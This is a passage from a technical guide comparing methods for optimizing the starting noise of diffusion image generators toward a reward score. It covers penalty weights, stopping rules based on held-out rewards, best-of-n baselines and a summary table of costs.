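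The norm penalty did much better on FLUX than on SDXL-Turbo, where most of the ImageReward disappeared at a lower Aesthetic Score. One likely reason is that the noise couldn't move as far on FLUX. If clipping limits the gradient's length, the FLUX settings let the noise, a vector of length 256, move about 5 units in total over 500 steps. The SDXL-Turbo settings allow 2.5 units in a single step. But a movement of 5 units also leaves almost nothing for the norm penalty to correct, so it's unclear why held-out rewards were so much better with the penalty than without it.

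### How much time projection saves

Hwang and Sung compared their projection with the penalties on FLUX, again with the Aesthetic Score as the target.

| Method | Steps | Seconds | Aesthetic Score | PickScore (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | 200 | 232.0 | 7.058 | 21.9 |
| Probability penalty | 200 | 255.4 | 7.024 | 21.8 |
| Spectral penalty | 200 | 235.5 | 7.133 | 22.0 |
| Projection | 60 | 69.7 | 7.120 | 22.0 |
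| Projection | 200 | 232.2 | 8.908 | 22.0 |

Projection matched the spectral penalty's Aesthetic Score in 30% of the time, but this may not be due to projection alone, because the two methods may have used different optimizers. The projection runs used Adam. The spectral penalty's held-out rewards are identical to the 200-step results from Hwang and colleagues, who used Nesterov momentum. In a separate sweep of penalty weights, the spectral penalty scored only 6.93 at the same weight. If that sweep used Adam, as seems likely, the choice of optimizer doesn't explain the gap.

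Projection's main demonstrated advantage over the spectral penalty is that it reaches a high reward sooner. In the older results, the spectral penalty had an Aesthetic Score of 8.44, an ImageReward of 0.840 and an HPSv2 of 0.293 after 500 steps, or about 10 minutes. Projection reached 8.91, 0.855 and 0.299 in under four minutes. Both methods kept the held-out rewards close to their starting levels, so these results don't show that projection is safer.

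### Why the rankings are uncertain

The people who ran these tests were testing their own methods. Hwang and Sung contributed to the spectral penalty, the block projection and *NoiseTilt*, and each new method outperformed the previous one in the paper that introduced it. The gains may well be real, but researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. Chang and colleagues had to reimplement the spectral penalty from its description. None of these reward tests directly compares the entropy penalty with the block projection, two of the strongest candidates.

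The weight can matter as much as the choice of penalty. Hwang and Sung tried four weights on FLUX. Each cell gives the Aesthetic Score, then HPSv2.

| Weight | Norm | Probability | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.19, 0.271 | 6.91, 0.261 | 7.10, 0.277 |
| 1 | 7.19, 0.277 | 6.95, 0.276 | 6.99, 0.276 |
| 2 | 6.86, 0.270 | 7.02, 0.286 | 6.93, 0.287 |
| 4 | 7.23, 0.289 | 6.99, 0.298 | 7.05, 0.293 |

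Every penalty had its best HPSv2 score at a weight of 4, the largest tried, with little or no loss of reward. Larger weights might have done better. The main experiments used a weight of 2, so they probably understate how well the penalties can preserve image quality.

Held-out rewards can share the target reward's errors, and they also favour slow methods. Suppose two methods trade image quality for reward in the same way, but one moves half as fast. After 200 steps, the slower method will have the scores that the faster one had after 100. Its target reward will be lower than the faster method's and its held-out scores will be better, so a table of final scores would make it look safer.

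### Choosing a method

A good first step is to check whether the reward depends on the prompt. Brightness, colour and the Aesthetic Score don't, so they need a strong constraint. A weaker one is often enough for rewards that do. In the PickScore test by Hwang and colleagues, for example, ImageReward rose slightly even without a penalty, from 0.48 to 0.52.

The choice also depends on the generator and the time available:

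- If the reward has no usable gradient, best-of-n sampling is the simplest option. ZeNO or a search over fixed seeds may go further.
- For a one-step generator and a differentiable reward, the block projection has the best published combination of reward, held-out scores and speed.
- The entropy penalty is a reasonable alternative, especially on SDXL-Turbo, where it has the strongest results among the penalties.
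- For a multi-step generator, *NoiseTilt* needs only one sampling run, whereas Direct Noise Optimization repeats the whole run at every update.
- If the picture's composition has to survive, methods that keep adding fresh noise, such as ORIGEN, are a poor fit.

Rescaling the vector to its original length costs almost nothing and can accompany any of the penalties.

### Setting the strength

A penalty weight means little until the two gradients are on the same scale. One way to match them is to update the noise with

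g = ∇r − λ · (‖∇r‖/‖∇L‖) · ∇L,

where L is the penalty and both gradients are taken with respect to the noise. At λ = 1, the reward and the penalty pull equally hard, whatever their units.

With this form, a small step changes the reward in proportion to 1 + λ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the reward's gradient and the direction that lowers the penalty. The reward therefore always rises if λ is below 1, but with λ = 2 it falls whenever θ is above 120 degrees. If the two directions are unrelated, they are nearly perpendicular and the reward still rises. But if clipping fixes the total length of the step, λ = 2 in that case reduces movement along the reward's gradient to about 1/√5, or 45%, of what it would be without the penalty.

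A penalty's gradient normally shrinks as the noise becomes typical. Matching it to the reward's gradient at every step scales it back up, so the optimizer keeps correcting noise that needs no correction. A simple but untested alternative is to measure the ratio of the two gradients once, on noise that has drifted to the edge of its normal range, and use that ratio as the penalty's fixed weight for the rest of the run.

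The next step is to try several weights on a few prompts. Weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 are a reasonable start, and the range can be extended if the best result is at either end. Each weight should use the same prompts and starting vectors, so that differences between seeds don't hide the effect of the weight. Five prompts, two seeds and four weights make 40 runs. At the speeds that Hwang and Sung report, these take about 13 minutes on SDXL-Turbo with 50 steps per run, or 2 hours and 40 minutes on FLUX with 200 steps. The final evaluation should use prompts that weren't used to choose the weight.

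The results should be compared at equal reward, as in the FLUX table. If the weights form a smooth series, it also helps to see how much other metrics worsen with each increase in reward. *NoiseTilt* reports such a sweep over ρ, the share of the noise variance that comes from the reward.

| ρ | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.11 | 1.243 | 0.296 |
| 0.2 | 7.33 | 1.339 | 0.298 |
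| 0.3 | 7.45 | 1.257 | 0.293 |
| 0.5 | 7.59 | 1.159 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 7.76 | 0.958 | 0.279 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.2 improved all three scores. Beyond 0.2, each gain in Aesthetic Score came with a drop in ImageReward. The largest drop came at the last step, which raised Aesthetic Score by 0.17 points and lowered ImageReward by 0.20. The usual setting is 0.3, but 0.2 looks slightly safer in this table.

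### Deciding when to stop

Each run should save the noise vector every 10 to 25 steps, along with the reward, at least one held-out reward and the noise diagnostics. The held-out reward determines when to stop, and the diagnostics are useful for deciding whether to try a stronger constraint next or add another reward to the objective.

The held-out reward can recover after a drop, so stopping at the first one would be too hasty. In the FLUX run with the spectral penalty, ImageReward was 0.880 after 100 steps, fell to 0.754 after 200, and recovered to 0.840 by step 500. These are averages over many prompts, and the reward for a single image will fluctuate more. A better rule is to stop when the held-out reward is clearly below its best value at two checkpoints in a row, then return the last checkpoint before the drop.

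A held-out reward used to decide when to stop is no longer fully held out, because the stopping rule selects a noise vector partly for its high score on that reward. The score will therefore be somewhat inflated. Judging the final images requires another reward that wasn't used for tuning or stopping, or people who don't know which method made each image.

### Comparing with best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is the natural baseline for noise optimization because its noise needs no correction. A fair comparison gives both methods the same computing time. Each gradient step runs the generator forwards and then backwards, which takes very roughly three times as long as generating an image, so 200 steps should be compared with about 600 draws.

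On FLUX, Hwang and Sung found an average Aesthetic Score of 6.53 for the best of 60 draws and 6.65 for the best of 200. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 600 would average about 6.75. That is well below the 8.9 reached with projection, but within half a point of the scores reached with the penalties after 200 steps.

With multi-step generators, best-of-n is harder to beat on a small compute budget. In the *NoiseTilt* tests, it reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.73 with 500 network evaluations, almost matching Direct Noise Optimization's 6.77. It also scored higher on held-out rewards, with an HPSv2 of 0.289 compared with 0.272, and needed no backward passes. If best-of-n reaches the desired reward in the time available, there is little reason to optimize the noise.

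### An example run

The numbers in this example are made up. Someone wants a more attractive picture of a fox from SDXL-Turbo. They use the Aesthetic Score as the reward, the entropy penalty as the constraint and ImageReward to decide when to stop. On slightly drifted noise, the reward's gradient has length 0.06 and the penalty's has length 0.0015, a ratio of 40. A weight of 1 therefore means multiplying the penalty by 40, and a weight of 2 means multiplying it by 80.

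Both runs start from the same noise. "Power" is the highest average power in any frequency band, which should stay below about 1.13.

| Step | Weight 1: Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | Power | Weight 2: Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 5.4 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 5.8 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 6.1 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
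| 75 | 6.6 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 6.4 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.7 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 125 | 7.1 | 0.51 | 1.31 | 6.9 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 150 | – | – | – | 7.1 | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| 175 | – | – | – | 7.2 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

The rule is to stop once ImageReward has been more than 0.15 below its best value at two checkpoints in a row. With weight 1, this happens at steps 100 and 125, so the run returns the vector from step 75, which has an Aesthetic Score of 6.6. With weight 2, it happens at steps 150 and 175, and the run returns the vector from step 125, with a score of 6.9.

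After 100 steps, weight 1 has the higher reward but weight 2 has the higher ImageReward, so that comparison doesn't show which weight is better. At an equal Aesthetic Score of 6.9, ImageReward is 0.74 with weight 1 and 0.89 with weight 2, so weight 2 is the better choice. In both runs, the power leaves its normal range at about the time ImageReward drops, which suggests that drift contributed to the decline and that a weight of 4 is worth trying.

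The second run takes 70 seconds at 0.4 seconds per step, enough time to generate about 525 ordinary images. If ordinary images for this prompt have an average Aesthetic Score of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 525 will score about 6.4. The optimized fox scores roughly half a point higher. Before accepting it, the user checks it with PickScore, which was not used in the run, and compares it by eye with the best ordinary image.

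### Summary of the methods

The times for the norm, KL, Pix2Pix-Zero, spectral and entropy penalties come from Chang and colleagues. The time for the probability penalty is its running time in the FLUX comparison minus the norm penalty's.

| Method | What it constrains | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | Length | Any pattern with the right length | 0.46 ms per step; one weight |
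| Exact rescaling | Length | Any pattern with the right length | Negligible; no weight |
| KL penalty | Mean and variance | Any pattern with the right mean and variance | 0.41 ms per step; one weight |
| Probability penalty | Mean and covariance of shuffled entries | Spatial patterns, because of the shuffling | About 0.1 seconds per step on FLUX; one weight |
| Pix2Pix-Zero penalty | Horizontal and vertical correlations, mean and variance | Diagonal relations and links between channels | 2.6 ms per step; one main weight |
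| Spectral penalty | Mean, length and average magnitudes in the spectrum | Uneven variance across the image | 0.71 ms per step; one main weight |
| Entropy penalty | Distribution of values and neighbouring pairs at three resolutions | Distant copies and links between channels | 15 ms per step; one main weight |
| Block projection | Magnitude and power in every frequency block | Patterns in the phases, such as uneven variance | About 0.5 ms per step on FLUX; no weight |
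| *NoiseTilt* | Sorted values, tile statistics and transformed values of the reward gradient | Patterns that fit within all the intervals | 68 ms per sampling step on FLUX; ρ needs tuning |
| ORIGEN | Distribution over many runs, approximately | Faults in a single vector | 50 evaluations with gradients |
| ZeNO | Length, and the distribution approximately | Patterns with the right length | 3,200 evaluations without gradients |
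| Fixed seeds | Strength of any pattern chosen in advance | Moderate shifts, which grow with the number of seeds | 100 to 1,000 evaluations without gradients |
| MIRA | A rough measure of change along the sampling path | Different images with the same measure | About 5 minutes per image on Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| Best-of-n | Every candidate is an ordinary Gaussian draw | Images that the reward overrates | n images; no gradients |
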